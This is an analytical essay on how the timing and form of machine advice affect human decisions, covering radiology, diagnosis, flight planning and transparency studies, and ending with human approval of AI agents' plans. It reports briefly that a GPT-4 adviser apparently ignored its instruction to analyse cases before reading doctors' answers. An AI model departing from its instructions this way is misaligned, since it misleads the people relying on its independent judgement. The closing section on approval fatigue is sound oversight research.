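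Radiologists who saw the output at once marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first (p = 0.07). The flag's effect is clearest near the 60% threshold, where the model rated findings almost equally likely but flagged only some of them. Radiologists who saw the output at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%, so the flag made about half as much difference when it came second.

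This weaker pull helped when the model was wrong and hurt when it was right. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the kinds of finding on which they expected experts to agree. When the model was right about these, the radiologists who saw its output at once were correct 96% of the time and those who answered first 94%. When the model was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If $p$ is the share of findings that the model gets wrong, answering first produces more correct diagnoses only when

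$$0.04p > 0.02(1-p)$$

which means that the model must be wrong more than a third of the time. Over the whole set of findings, it was wrong about 6% of the time. With groups of 11 and eight, the differences are too uncertain for the threshold to be more than a rough guide.

The radiologists who answered first hardly used the model. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the model's flags, so their final diagnoses were almost the same as if they had worked without it. Answering first protected them from the model's mistakes mainly because they rarely changed their answers afterward. Leaving the model out would have protected them almost as well.

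Order also seemed to matter less for urgent findings. When the model flagged a finding that needed immediate care, radiologists in the two groups marked it about equally often (67% and 65%). For less urgent findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their results. They suggest that the radiologists may have worked harder on the urgent findings and so paid less attention to the flags.

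In an online experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others used one of three designs that held the suggestion back: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds, or had to press a button to see it.

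The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The middle row is an estimate that follows from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Holding the suggestion back more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI, and their overall results did not improve. As with the radiologists, holding the suggestion back seems to have reduced both the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice.

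The experiment can't show how much answering first contributed. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three designs and found no significant differences among them, so a 30-second wait may work as well as making people answer first. If the people who answered first did about as well as the pooled figure, many of them must have chosen the right ingredient and then switched to the AI's wrong one. The radiologists almost never changed their answers, but they were experts doing familiar work, and the online workers may have had little confidence in their first answers.

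### When the advice is usually good

Doctors can still benefit from a good adviser when they consult it after writing their own answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven of them could use the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote their own answers using conventional reference sources, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and could revise what they had written.

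The doctors who used the AI first scored 85%, and those who used it second scored 82%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 8 percentage points, so the overall scores don't show that either order is better. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice, so these doctors, unlike the radiologists, made considerable use of advice that came late.

The AI-first group scored about nine points higher (p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it is modest evidence against the human-first order. Consulting the AI second also did some harm, lowering the doctors' scores on these decisions in 12 cases, though it raised them in 52.

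However, the two groups received different advice. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it appears not to have done so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, they checked whether the AI's diagnoses included all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses for the same case. All three appeared in 48% of cases when the AI had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had not. The doctors who answered first may therefore have scored lower because the AI repeated their ideas.

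Having the person plan first may keep them from anchoring on the AI's plan, but the AI may anchor on theirs if it receives it before working out its own. Agreement between the two plans would then be weak evidence that either is right. A designer can avoid this problem by having the AI finish its plan before it receives the person's, and hiding the AI's plan until the person has committed to one.

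The experiment can't show whether answering first protects doctors from bad advice, because the researchers didn't deliberately add errors to the AI's advice. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group of doctors, so following it usually made sense. In such a test, answering first has little benefit except practice at working alone.

### Before or after the evidence

Planners can also see a machine's proposal before or after they look at the evidence, whether or not they have to commit to an answer. Pilot A9, for example, compared the computer's route with the original before he opened a weather map. Two experiments on AI summaries are relevant to this choice of order, though neither involved planning.

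In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading a description of each. They then read an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews, and rated the product again after each step. Half the conditions put the summary first and half put the reviews first. The summary moved ratings by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first, and by about 0.4 when it followed the reviews. The reviews moved ratings by about the same amount whether they came first or second.

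Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first. But they measured how far each source moved people's ratings when it appeared, not whether the order changed their final ratings. A summary shown first might have a large effect that the reviews then undo. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved more towards the reviews, which suggests that direct evidence can correct an early summary if people go on to read that evidence.

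People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the AI summary had changed their rating more. It is therefore only weak evidence when a planner says the machine's proposal didn't affect their judgment.

Placement had a much smaller effect in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search results about disputed health issues, with an AI summary at the top of the page, in the middle or nowhere. A summary at the top changed attitudes by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations more than one in the middle. They found no effect of placement on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. People could read the page in any order, so the experiment tested the summary's prominence as much as its timing.

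### Why an early list can help

The best evidence for giving people a machine's ideas early comes from a study of family doctors. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 doctors diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. The doctors read a short description of each patient, then asked for any further information they wanted. In every case, an illness more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms.

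One group received no suggestions. Another saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A third group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. They could then ask more questions or change their answer.

The doctors who saw the early list diagnosed 69% of cases correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the late list and 63% for those who had no list. The early list was significantly better than no list (p = 0.027), but the late list was not. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not report a direct test of early against late. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the evidence that an early list helps is stronger than the evidence that it helps more than a late one.

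The lists also differed in content. The early list was the same for every doctor and always included the right diagnosis, while the late list was shorter and depended on what each doctor had asked. Showing the full list at both times would have been a cleaner test of order, though a real system that shows its list late would probably use the information the doctor had already gathered.

An early list also helped in a more realistic setting. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 family doctors saw actors who played patients. The doctors diagnosed 49.5% of the patients correctly without the list and 58.3% with it. Consultations took about 14 minutes either way, and the doctors did not order significantly more tests with the list. The experiment did not test a late list, so it can't show whether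 an early one is better. The session with the list always came second, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but the researchers found no sign that accuracy improved with practice within either session.

These results seem to conflict with the evidence that an early proposal narrows thought. Family doctors usually think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds, and these guide what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A late list arrives after most of the questioning is done. A doctor who never thought of a blood clot in the lung may not have asked the questions that would make it look likely when it appears on the list.

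An early list of 17 diagnoses also differs from an early recommendation because the doctor has to find out more about the patient before he can choose among them, whereas he can simply accept a single suggestion. According to *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, several studies suggest that doctors tend to accept such suggestions. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, note evidence that inaccurate suggestions can cause diagnostic errors.

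The memory model described earlier shows why a list has to be nearly complete. When a pilot had seen only the eastern route, the western one had a 51% chance of not occurring to him in five attempts. Suppose he instead sees a list of three of the four kinds of route, without the western one, and each of the three becomes five times as likely to come to mind as the western. The western route's chance on each attempt falls to 1 in 16, and its chance of not occurring to him in five attempts rises to

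$$\left(\frac{15}{16}\right)^5 \approx 0.72$$

If the list includes the western route, he doesn't have to remember it. An early list could therefore help more than a single suggestion when it is complete, but do more harm when it isn't. The family doctors' lists always included the right diagnosis, so these experiments didn't test what happens when it is missing. Weasel's set of enemy actions was incomplete, and some of its users repeated the omission.

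Researchers have not yet established how early lists of suggested diagnoses help doctors. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) expected a list to make family doctors less certain of their first idea and more willing to look further. In their first experiment, with 194 doctors, certainty fell slightly more with a list than without one, but the difference could be due to chance. In their second, with 248 doctors, those who had seen a list did not ask for significantly more information than those who had not, and they judged that neutral information supported their own diagnosis more strongly. The researchers suggest that doctors may have found their own diagnosis on the list and taken this as confirmation.

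The doctors in these experiments wrote down a diagnosis before they saw the list, whereas those who benefited in the 2014 experiment saw it before committing to anything. Making people answer first may have removed the effect the researchers were trying to explain. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would fit the weak results of the late list.

Machine suggestions can still help people who consult them after making their own plans. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, doctors and medical students worked through cases on their own, then consulted Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses. They added at least one clinically important diagnosis in 94 of 751 attempts, or 12.5%, and deleted none. In 44 attempts, however, they dropped an important test they had planned to order. Getting people to consult the suggestions at all may be harder. Kostopoulou and colleagues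 cite a trial in which junior doctors could consult Isabel during their ordinary work but did so only about 2% of the time.

For route planning, the nearest equivalent of an early list would be a set of broad options, such as passing east or west of the storms, flying over them or turning back. The pilot would still have to work out the details instead of accepting a finished route. But judging how each option would turn out takes more effort than recognising a familiar disease, so the doctors' results may not apply to pilots.

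### What it costs to answer first

The most obvious drawback of planning first is the extra time, but in the experiments this was smaller than one might expect. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray, whether they answered first or saw the model's output immediately. Everett and colleagues' doctors took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 seconds otherwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Six doctors in the group that answered first had not followed the instructions. When the researchers left them out, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

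However, writing down a diagnosis takes less work than drawing a route. Radiologists have to examine the image regardless of the model's output, so making them answer first adds little work. A pilot who has to produce a complete route before he sees the computer's does a job that the computer would otherwise have done for him, and in an emergency he may not have time.

People may also dislike the extra step of answering first. The radiologists who did so found the model useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% for the others, though the difference could be due to chance because there were so few of them. They also gave it much lower ratings for helping them work faster (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), even though they were no slower. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the designs people liked and trusted least were the ones that helped them most on questions the AI got wrong.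 But nearly all of Everett and colleagues' doctors enjoyed using the AI in either order, so the dislike may depend on what people get in return for the extra work.

People can easily evade a requirement they dislike. A pilot who wants to see the computer's route could unlock it by drawing any rough line across the map. The software would record that he had planned first, but he would have skipped the thinking the rule was meant to produce. Some of the six doctors who broke the instructions did something similar by giving the AI the case without their own answers.

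The most serious drawback of planning first may be that people become attached to their first answer. The radiologists kept nearly all their provisional diagnoses even though the model was more accurate than they were. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may find it burdensome to reopen a decision they have just made, and that they dislike abandoning finished work. This fits the wider finding that people who have formed an opinion tend to give advice too little weight.

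Confidence probably strengthens the attachment. In Kourtidis and colleagues' second experiment, the odds of changing a first diagnosis were about 32% lower for each extra point of confidence in it on a ten-point scale. More confident doctors also asked for less information. Their confidence may sometimes have been justified, so these results don't show that they were wrong to stop looking for more.

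A planner's first sketch can also be worse than the machine's plan, as it was for four of the ten planners who sketched their own routes for the flight from Oakland. If the computer had then shown them its northern route, some might have switched, but others might have defended the route they had just drawn. Planning first helps only if people then compare the two plans fairly, which is harder when they have drawn one of them themselves.

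Seeing the machine's answer early can prompt people to check their own. When radiologists marked a finding that the model had not flagged, those who had seen its output from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered first. The figures are imprecise because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but they suggest that people who have already made up their minds may assume the machine is wrong when it disagrees with them.

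### When showing the plan pays

Human-first order could improve decisions in brittle cases and still be a bad rule if it gives up too much in ordinary ones. Let $q$ be the share of cases that are brittle, $g$ the average gain from showing the machine's plan in an ordinary case, $d$ the amount by which showing it raises the chance that a person accepts a bad plan, and $L$ the average loss when that happens. Showing the plan pays when

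$$(1-q)g > qdL$$

The flight-planning experiment supplies rough values for $g$ and $d$. Over Oakland, 40% of the pilots without a route finder chose a detour that used about 3% more fuel, so the average gain from the computer's plan was about 1.2% of the fuel for a trip. On the way to San Antonio, the automatic suggestion raised the share of pilots who chose the poor route by 30 percentage points. If 1% of flights are brittle, the break-even loss is

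$$L = \frac{0.99 \times 0.012}{0.01 \times 0.3} \approx 4$$

Showing the plan is therefore better unless the average loss from accepting a bad one, $L$, exceeds the fuel for about four trips. Even a long diversion would rarely use that much fuel. An injured passenger or a damaged aircraft could easily be a greater loss, but $L$ is an average over all the flights on which a pilot accepts a bad route, including those on which nothing goes wrong. If the gap between the storms closes on one such flight in four, the loss on that flight would have to equal the fuel for about 16 trips to bring the average to four.

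The answer depends heavily on how common brittle cases are, which nobody knows in advance:

| Share of flights that are brittle | Break-even loss, in trips' fuel |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 5% | 0.8 |

The other inputs are almost as uncertain, because they come from groups of ten pilots. The data are compatible with $d$ anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.6, and at 0.6 the break-even loss would be two trips' fuel. The computer's proposal was sound on three flights, and Oakland was only one of them. If the proposals on the other two saved no fuel, $g$ would fall to 0.4% and the break-even loss to 1.3 trips' fuel. The calculation also leaves out the time that a finished plan saves, which would favour showing it.

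Above all, these inputs compare a machine plan with no machine plan. To choose between machine-first and human-first order, a designer needs to know how $g$ and $d$ change when the same plan appears later. Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists provide the nearest figures: seeing the output at once gained them two percentage points when the model was right and cost them four when it was wrong. With a model that is wrong 6% of the time, answering first would pay only if a mistake made when the model is wrong did about eight times as much harm as any other mistake:

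$$\frac{0.94 \times 0.02}{0.06 \times 0.04} \approx 7.8$$

A designer can vary the order from case to case. Buçinca and colleagues propose saving the more demanding designs for the few decisions where they are likely to help most. Suppose that 5% of flights have a warning sign, such as fast-growing summer storms, and that these flights include half of all brittle cases. If 1% of all flights are brittle, then 10% of flights with the sign are brittle, compared with about 0.5% of the rest. With the same values of $g$ and $d$, the break-even loss is about 0.4 trips' fuel for flights with the sign and 7.6 for the others. For any loss between those figures, the best rule is to show the plan at once on flights without the sign and hold it back on flights with it.

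The sign has to come from outside the tool's own model, for example from forecasters who can say how far to trust the forecast.

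## Do several options, explanations or critiques protect the planner?

Holding back the machine's plan loses some of its benefit when the plan is sound. A designer could instead show the plan immediately and change what appears with it. Layton and colleagues ended their 1994 article with several speculative, untested ideas of this kind.

One main idea was to have the computer find the best route of each distinct kind, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south, and let the pilot choose. This idea came from the sketchers on the flight from Portland, who thought about the forecast because they had to pick a leg out of DPR. Choosing between two finished routes might make pilots look at the same part of the map and ask the same question, without the slow search for an efficient path. Seeing several routes might also discourage pilots from rejecting one on a single criterion.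 The other main idea was for the software to warn the pilot when a route ran close to a developing storm, or not to suggest such a route.

### Several plans instead of one

The first idea, showing the best route in each class, works poorly on the researchers' own test cases. All 30 pilots flew north from Portland, and the cautious ones differed from the rest in how much room they left beside the storm. Layton and colleagues treated all northern routes as one class, so the software would have shown the same northern route as before, close to the storm, plus a southern one that no pilot chose. To prompt pilots to consider how far to stay from the storm, it would have needed to show two northern routes, one close to the storm and one farther away.

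For the flight to San Antonio, the default limits allowed no turbulence or precipitation, and the better western route did not meet them. A search for the best route of each kind under those limits would have left that route out or replaced it with a longer one. To include it, the software would have to loosen its limits for some kinds of route and show the pilot that it had done so.

Plans from one program can also look different but share a flaw. Every route the Flight Planning Testbed found was the shortest path based on the same forecast, so a northern and a southern detour would both tend to run along the edge of a storm. A more useful pair might come from two forecasts, one in which the storms stay put and one in which they grow. The pilot could then see which route depended on the storms not growing.

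How people compare plans depends on what the screen lists. The software's comparison table gave each route's arrival time, flight time, remaining fuel and distance. In a sample screen that Layton and colleagues reproduce, two of the four routes differ by three minutes, 268 pounds of fuel and four nautical miles. A pilot could rank the routes from those figures without looking at the map, but none of the figures shows how close a route passes to a storm. Adding more routes to the table would give the pilot more options to compare, but no new criteria for comparing them.

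The San Antonio results suggest that a second plan isn't enough to protect the planner. Several pilots in the automatic group found the western route on their own and still went back to the eastern one. They might have treated the two routes more evenly if the computer had presented them together from the start, since the eastern route would not have been the default.

Layton and colleagues also warned that people may fixate on the whole set of suggestions, and so overlook a better plan that is not in it or fail to notice that a suggestion is poor. Results from other tasks partly support this. Five of the 18 people who used Weasel repeated the gap in its set of enemy actions. Family doctors did better with an early list of possible diagnoses, but the lists they were given always contained the right one.

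Software can also show planners the pieces for building a plan. Layton and colleagues imagined a map that hid or dimmed every airway with more than light turbulence and left the pilot to connect the rest. The helicopter experiment by Friesen and colleagues tested a similar display, which marked where a pilot could safely turn. With that display, seven of the eight pilots found the shorter route through the gap, compared with two when the computer suggested a finished route.

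Using the gap required two turns and the display accounted for only one, so these pilots went beyond what the software had worked out. With only eight pilots, each using both displays, an exact test comparing seven successes with two gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.13, depending on which pilots succeeded with which display. In the two situations that the program handled badly, the display did no better than a plain map, so it seems to have avoided the harm of a finished suggestion without improving on unaided judgment.

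### Warnings and withheld routes

Layton and colleagues already knew that the route finder couldn't account for how a storm might develop. A warning about nearby storms would target that flaw using a crude distance rule, which needs only the positions of the storm and the route. With a wide enough margin, the rule would have flagged the eastern route.

It might also have flagged the computer's route from Portland, which passed close to the forecast storm but which the researchers considered reasonable. Any margin wide enough to flag most bad routes will also flag some good ones, and when bad routes are rare, most warnings will be about good routes. Suppose the computer's route is poor on 1% of flights, and the warning appears on 90% of those flights and 5% of the others. In 10,000 flights, it would appear for 90 poor routes and 495 acceptable ones. Pilots who learn that about 85% of the warnings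 are false alarms may stop looking into them.

Pilots may also come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that the route is safe. Skitka's students missed far more events when they had a monitoring aid that failed to announce them than when they had no aid. Storm warnings could likewise make pilots more likely to accept the ten poor routes that the warnings miss in this example, and routes that are poor for reasons unrelated to storms.

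Withholding the route avoids the problem of ignored warnings, because the pilot has no warning to dismiss. On the flight to San Antonio, the software would have had to find a longer route within its strict limits or report that there was none. If it found none, the pilots would have been in much the same position as the sketchers, one of whom flew between the two severe storms anyway, while another wasted a great deal of fuel going around the entire storm. But a pilot who never sees the shorter route can't decide that it is worth the risk, for example when a passenger is seriously ill.

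A warning is better when the pilot can judge the hazard better than the software can, and withholding the route is better when almost no pilot should accept the hazard. The eastern route was arguably of the second type, since S6 and A9 both chose it and then said in interviews that they preferred a western one. Layton and colleagues also suggested having the flight crew check the dispatcher's route, or the dispatcher check the crew's. A second person could help with hazards nobody has written a rule for, provided that person has not already adopted the computer's assessment of the problem.

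### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explaining an AI's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether they were right or wrong. Explanations should help people notice when the AI's reasons are bad, but they did not make people more accurate in this study. It used tasks from three datasets and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help without explanations had already made people more accurate than either they or the AI would have been alone.

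Bansal and colleagues point out that earlier studies had found benefits from explanations only where the AI alone did better than both the person and the best human-AI team. A short calculation shows why that pattern is suspicious. Suppose that explanations simply lead people to adopt the AI's answer in an extra share $x$ of cases, without helping them pick which cases. If the AI is right in a fraction $a$ of those cases and the person would have been right in a fraction $h$, accuracy changes by

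$$x(a - h)$$

When $x = 0.1$, explanations raise accuracy by two percentage points if the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 70%, so they look helpful. If the two are equally accurate, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, accuracy does not change. In a brittle case, where $a$ is close to zero, the same explanations lower accuracy by about seven points. An explanation can therefore improve average results by persuasion alone, and a designer who tests it only with a strong AI on ordinary cases will not detect this.

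The experiment predates today's language models, whose explanations are far more detailed and fluent. This gives planners more to check, but it also makes the explanations more persuasive. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, written advice from a language model misled the doctors even though they had been trained to evaluate such advice.

### Displays of the program's reasoning

Research on uncrewed vehicles has produced more encouraging results, and its tasks are closer to planning. In a typical task, an operator has to send one of several drones, boats or ground robots on a mission, and a program recommends a plan. The researchers vary how much of the program's reasoning the operator sees, which they call transparency. Many use three levels. The first shows the program's goal, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds the predicted outcome.

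In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles and chose between two plans from a software agent. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) used a similar setting in which people defended a base, and examined response time and workload as well as decision quality. The trade publication Military Embedded Systems summarises a series of experiments by US Army researchers on agent transparency. People given more transparency were better at accepting the agent's plan when it was correct and rejecting it when it was incorrect.

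That is the pattern a remedy should produce, and it differs from Bansal and colleagues' result, in which acceptance rose for both good and bad advice. The kind of information shown may explain the difference. An explanation of one answer gives reasons to believe it, while the displays in the vehicle experiments can set both plans side by side. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), for instance, participants could see how the program weighed each capability and which vehicle it rated better or worse. Someone reading such a comparison can check each line for errors.

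The same paper left the lowest level of transparency out of its experiment because earlier studies had consistently found poor outcomes with it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) indicates the size of the benefit. The researchers based the sample size for its first experiment, with 150 missions per person, on an effect of 0.43 standard deviations from their previous work, which called for 73 students. If the differences between people follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that about two in three people use the advice more accurately with the fuller display.

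The paper's main question is whether people should choose how much of the reasoning to see. Giving planners that choice may not protect them in brittle cases. A planner who opens the details only when a plan looks odd will leave them closed when a bad plan looks fine, as most pilots with a route finder left the enlarged map closed on the flight from Portland. A fixed display avoids this problem but shows everyone information they usually don't need.

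Two features of these experiments make it hard to apply the results to the pilots. First, when there are only two plans and one is right, a person who spots the fault in Plan A only has to choose Plan B, whereas A9 had to draw his alternative and then defend it. Second, the programs were often wrong. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), the recommendation was wrong on a quarter of the missions, so participants had good reason to keep checking. Someone whose tool errs once in a hundred flights may stop reading the display, even if it is excellent.

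A display can also show only the reasoning that took place. The route finder's full reasoning on the way to San Antonio would have been that the eastern route was the shortest one within the limits on turbulence and precipitation. All of that is true, but a pilot would still have had to notice that the reliability of the forecast was missing. That may be easier with a list of four factors than with a line on a map. However, the vehicle experiments mainly tested how well people chose between plans using factors already in the task, rather than whether they noticed a missing one.

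### Stated confidence

A program could attach a number to its plan to show how sure it is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested whether this helps. Only some participants saw the program's confidence in its recommendation, but all of them worked with both low and high transparency. Higher transparency made their use of the program more accurate, but confidence information did not. This may be because a number indicates how far to trust the program but gives people nothing to check the recommendation against.

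Brittle cases pose a further problem, because a program can't calculate the effect of something it doesn't represent. Suppose that a tool reports 98% confidence in every plan, and that this is correct whenever its model covers everything that matters. In the other 5% of cases, only 40% of its plans are sound. Overall, the share of sound plans is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.95$$

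A designer who checked the tool's record would find that it was right 95% of the time when it reported 98% confidence, which looks like slight overconfidence. In the brittle cases, it is right only 40% of the time but still reports 98%. Good average calibration therefore doesn't protect planners in the cases where they most need a warning.

Designers can partly work around this by describing a gap they know about, even when the program can't reason about it. Layton and colleagues knew that their route finder assumed the forecast was correct, so the screen could have carried a fixed note that the route was safe only if the storms developed as predicted. But pilots might soon stop reading a note that never changed. A better version would show what would happen to each route if the nearest storm moved 20 miles, which doesn't require a theory of how storms develop.

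When designers don't know where a program's gaps are, the program can at least flag cases unlike those it has handled before. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* (1996) explains why this matters for programs built from experts' rules. Such a program covers a huge number of possible combinations of data, and nobody asks the experts about most of them. Experts' answers about combinations outside their experience are rather speculative. Methods exist for checking that a set of rules is complete, but the paper describes them as not very useful in practice.

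A check for unfamiliar cases works only if whatever makes the case unusual appears in the data, as with a sensor reading far outside the normal range. It would not have flagged the summer storms over Texas, because the weather map for the flight to San Antonio looked normal. The danger came from a feature of ordinary storms that the program had ignored on every flight.

### A program that comments on the planner's work

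Philip Smith's group also tried reversing the roles, with the person doing the work and the computer looking for mistakes. They studied blood bank technologists, who must work out which antibodies a patient's blood contains before a transfusion. The technologists test the blood against sample cells with known markers and use the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies out. Missing an antibody can be dangerous because the patient's body may then attack the donated blood.

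Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, gave one group of technologists a program that critiqued their reasoning as they worked and gave another group no decision support. Over four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). That group also tended to do better on the one case where the program's knowledge was not fully adequate.

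Guerlain and colleagues call the result for that one case a trend, which is much weaker evidence than the overall p-value. The overall figure includes cases that the program handled well, where a competent critic should help. For brittle cases, the important finding is that the critic did not seem to make matters worse, though only one case supports this.

The researchers' explanation fits what happened at DPR. People who do the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, and the computer's comments relate to the step they are working on. This timing also distinguishes critiquing from the usual human-first order, in which the person finishes an answer and then sees a competing one. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study hardly ever went back to a finished diagnosis. A comment made halfway through requires a smaller change, and it comes before the person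 has built anything on the mistake.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (first published in 1996), compared the critic with a more automated design. In a pilot study with 32 certified technologists, one version of the program completed parts of the analysis on request, while the critic had technologists do the analysis themselves and critiqued their work. Technologists made 29% more errors with the more automated version than with the critic. This could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points, as could the 31% that Smith and colleagues reported for the flight-planning experiments. If technologists with the critic made errors 20% of the time, the others would have made them about 26% of the time on the first reading and 49% on the second.

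This study compared the program that did part of the work with a critic, which the 1995 experiment had found to prevent errors. It therefore does not by itself show that automation induces errors, although it is often read that way. Technologists who let the program do part of the work might have done no worse than technologists with no program. Separating the harm of one design from the benefit of the other would take a third group without computer support. The study does give designers who have already decided to use such a program a reason to prefer the critic. It also adds to the evidence that automation can mislead people who have asked for it.

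### When the critic is wrong

A critic built on an incomplete model has the same gaps as a planner built on that model. If the route finder had critiqued the pilots' sketches, it would have caught some real mistakes. For example, it could have compared fuel use and steered the pilots who sketched routes south from Oakland towards the faster northern side. But it would not have flagged S6's route between the storms on the way to San Antonio, and it might have flagged the cautious routes sketched from Portland as a waste of fuel.

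A critic that makes mistaken objections can do more harm than no critic. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 planners face a brittle case and 20 of them would make a bad plan on their own. The critic gets two of those bad plans corrected but wrongly objects to 40 of the 80 good ones. If one in ten of those 40 planners gives in, four good plans become bad, and the number of bad plans rises from 20 to 22. In this example, the critic does more harm than good once planners yield to more than one in 20 of its mistaken objections. A critic therefore needs users who can tell a good objection from a bad one, and Guerlain and colleagues' case for critiquing depends on users having done the reasoning themselves.

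This also means that a critic saves little work. Pilots in Chen and Pritchett's study took longer to land in an emergency when they used software to check their own plans. A critic would suit a dispatcher preparing a flight on the ground better than a crew handling an emergency.

Identifying antibodies also differs from planning because the technologist's answer is right or wrong, and much of the work follows rules that a program can check. A critic of a flight plan would often have to address matters of judgment, such as whether a wider margin is worth an extra three minutes. It could still prompt the pilot to say what they would do if the storm moved north, without having to judge which answer is right.

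### How the remedies rank for planning tasks

Displaying the program's reasoning has the most support in tasks where people choose between plans. Several experiments had similar results, with people becoming better at both accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones. The main doubt is whether people would still improve when errors are rare and nobody supplies the right alternative.

Showing possible moves instead of a finished plan comes next. Only eight pilots tested it, but they were experienced and had to find the route themselves in situations the program's model didn't cover. For a designer worried mainly about such situations, that makes the result more relevant than those of the larger experiments with two ready-made plans.

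Critiquing would rank first for expert work in general, because practising technologists made far fewer mistakes with it. But that evidence comes from diagnosis, and the nearest result from planning is that checking one's own plans with software can be slow. Offering the best plan of each kind ranks lower, because the pilots' behaviour on the way to San Antonio suggests that a second route often won't be enough, and Weasel's users show that people can copy a gap in the set they are given. The case for storm warnings and withheld routes rests on Layton and colleagues' reasoning, although a rule that withholds routes between severe storms is easy to add and would have stopped the one bad suggestion in their experiment.

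Stated confidence ranks last among the safeguards because it did not improve accuracy when tested in a task with two plans. Explanations that only argue for the machine's answer rank equally low. Bansal and colleagues found that such explanations made people accept wrong advice more often. Their study did not involve planning, but a feature with that effect is a poor safeguard for a planner who has already seen the machine's plan.

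## What does this imply for people who approve AI agents' plans?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, booking flights or sending payments. Before a larger task, it often drafts a plan and waits for the user to accept, change or reject it. This process is machine-first by design, because the user sees the agent's plan before making one of their own. Layton's pilots would have flown the route they chose themselves and could have turned around, whereas an agent carries out the plan once the user approves it.

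### Approving steps and approving plans

The best figures on approval come from coding agents. Claude Code long asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

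Neither figure measures how well people review commands or plans. If 97% of the commands are harmless, approving 97% of them could be right. A user who rejects a plan may have found a flaw or may want something else. Still, the gap between the two figures suggests that people give plans more thought than single commands. Plans come up less often, and each one determines more of the work.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced on the screen by a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the fact that people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. The testers may also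 have been less careful than usual because none of their own work was at risk. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product.

That change came in August 2026, when an automated check began to replace user approval of individual actions by default on most Anthropic subscriptions. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which passes final approval to a separate reviewer agent.

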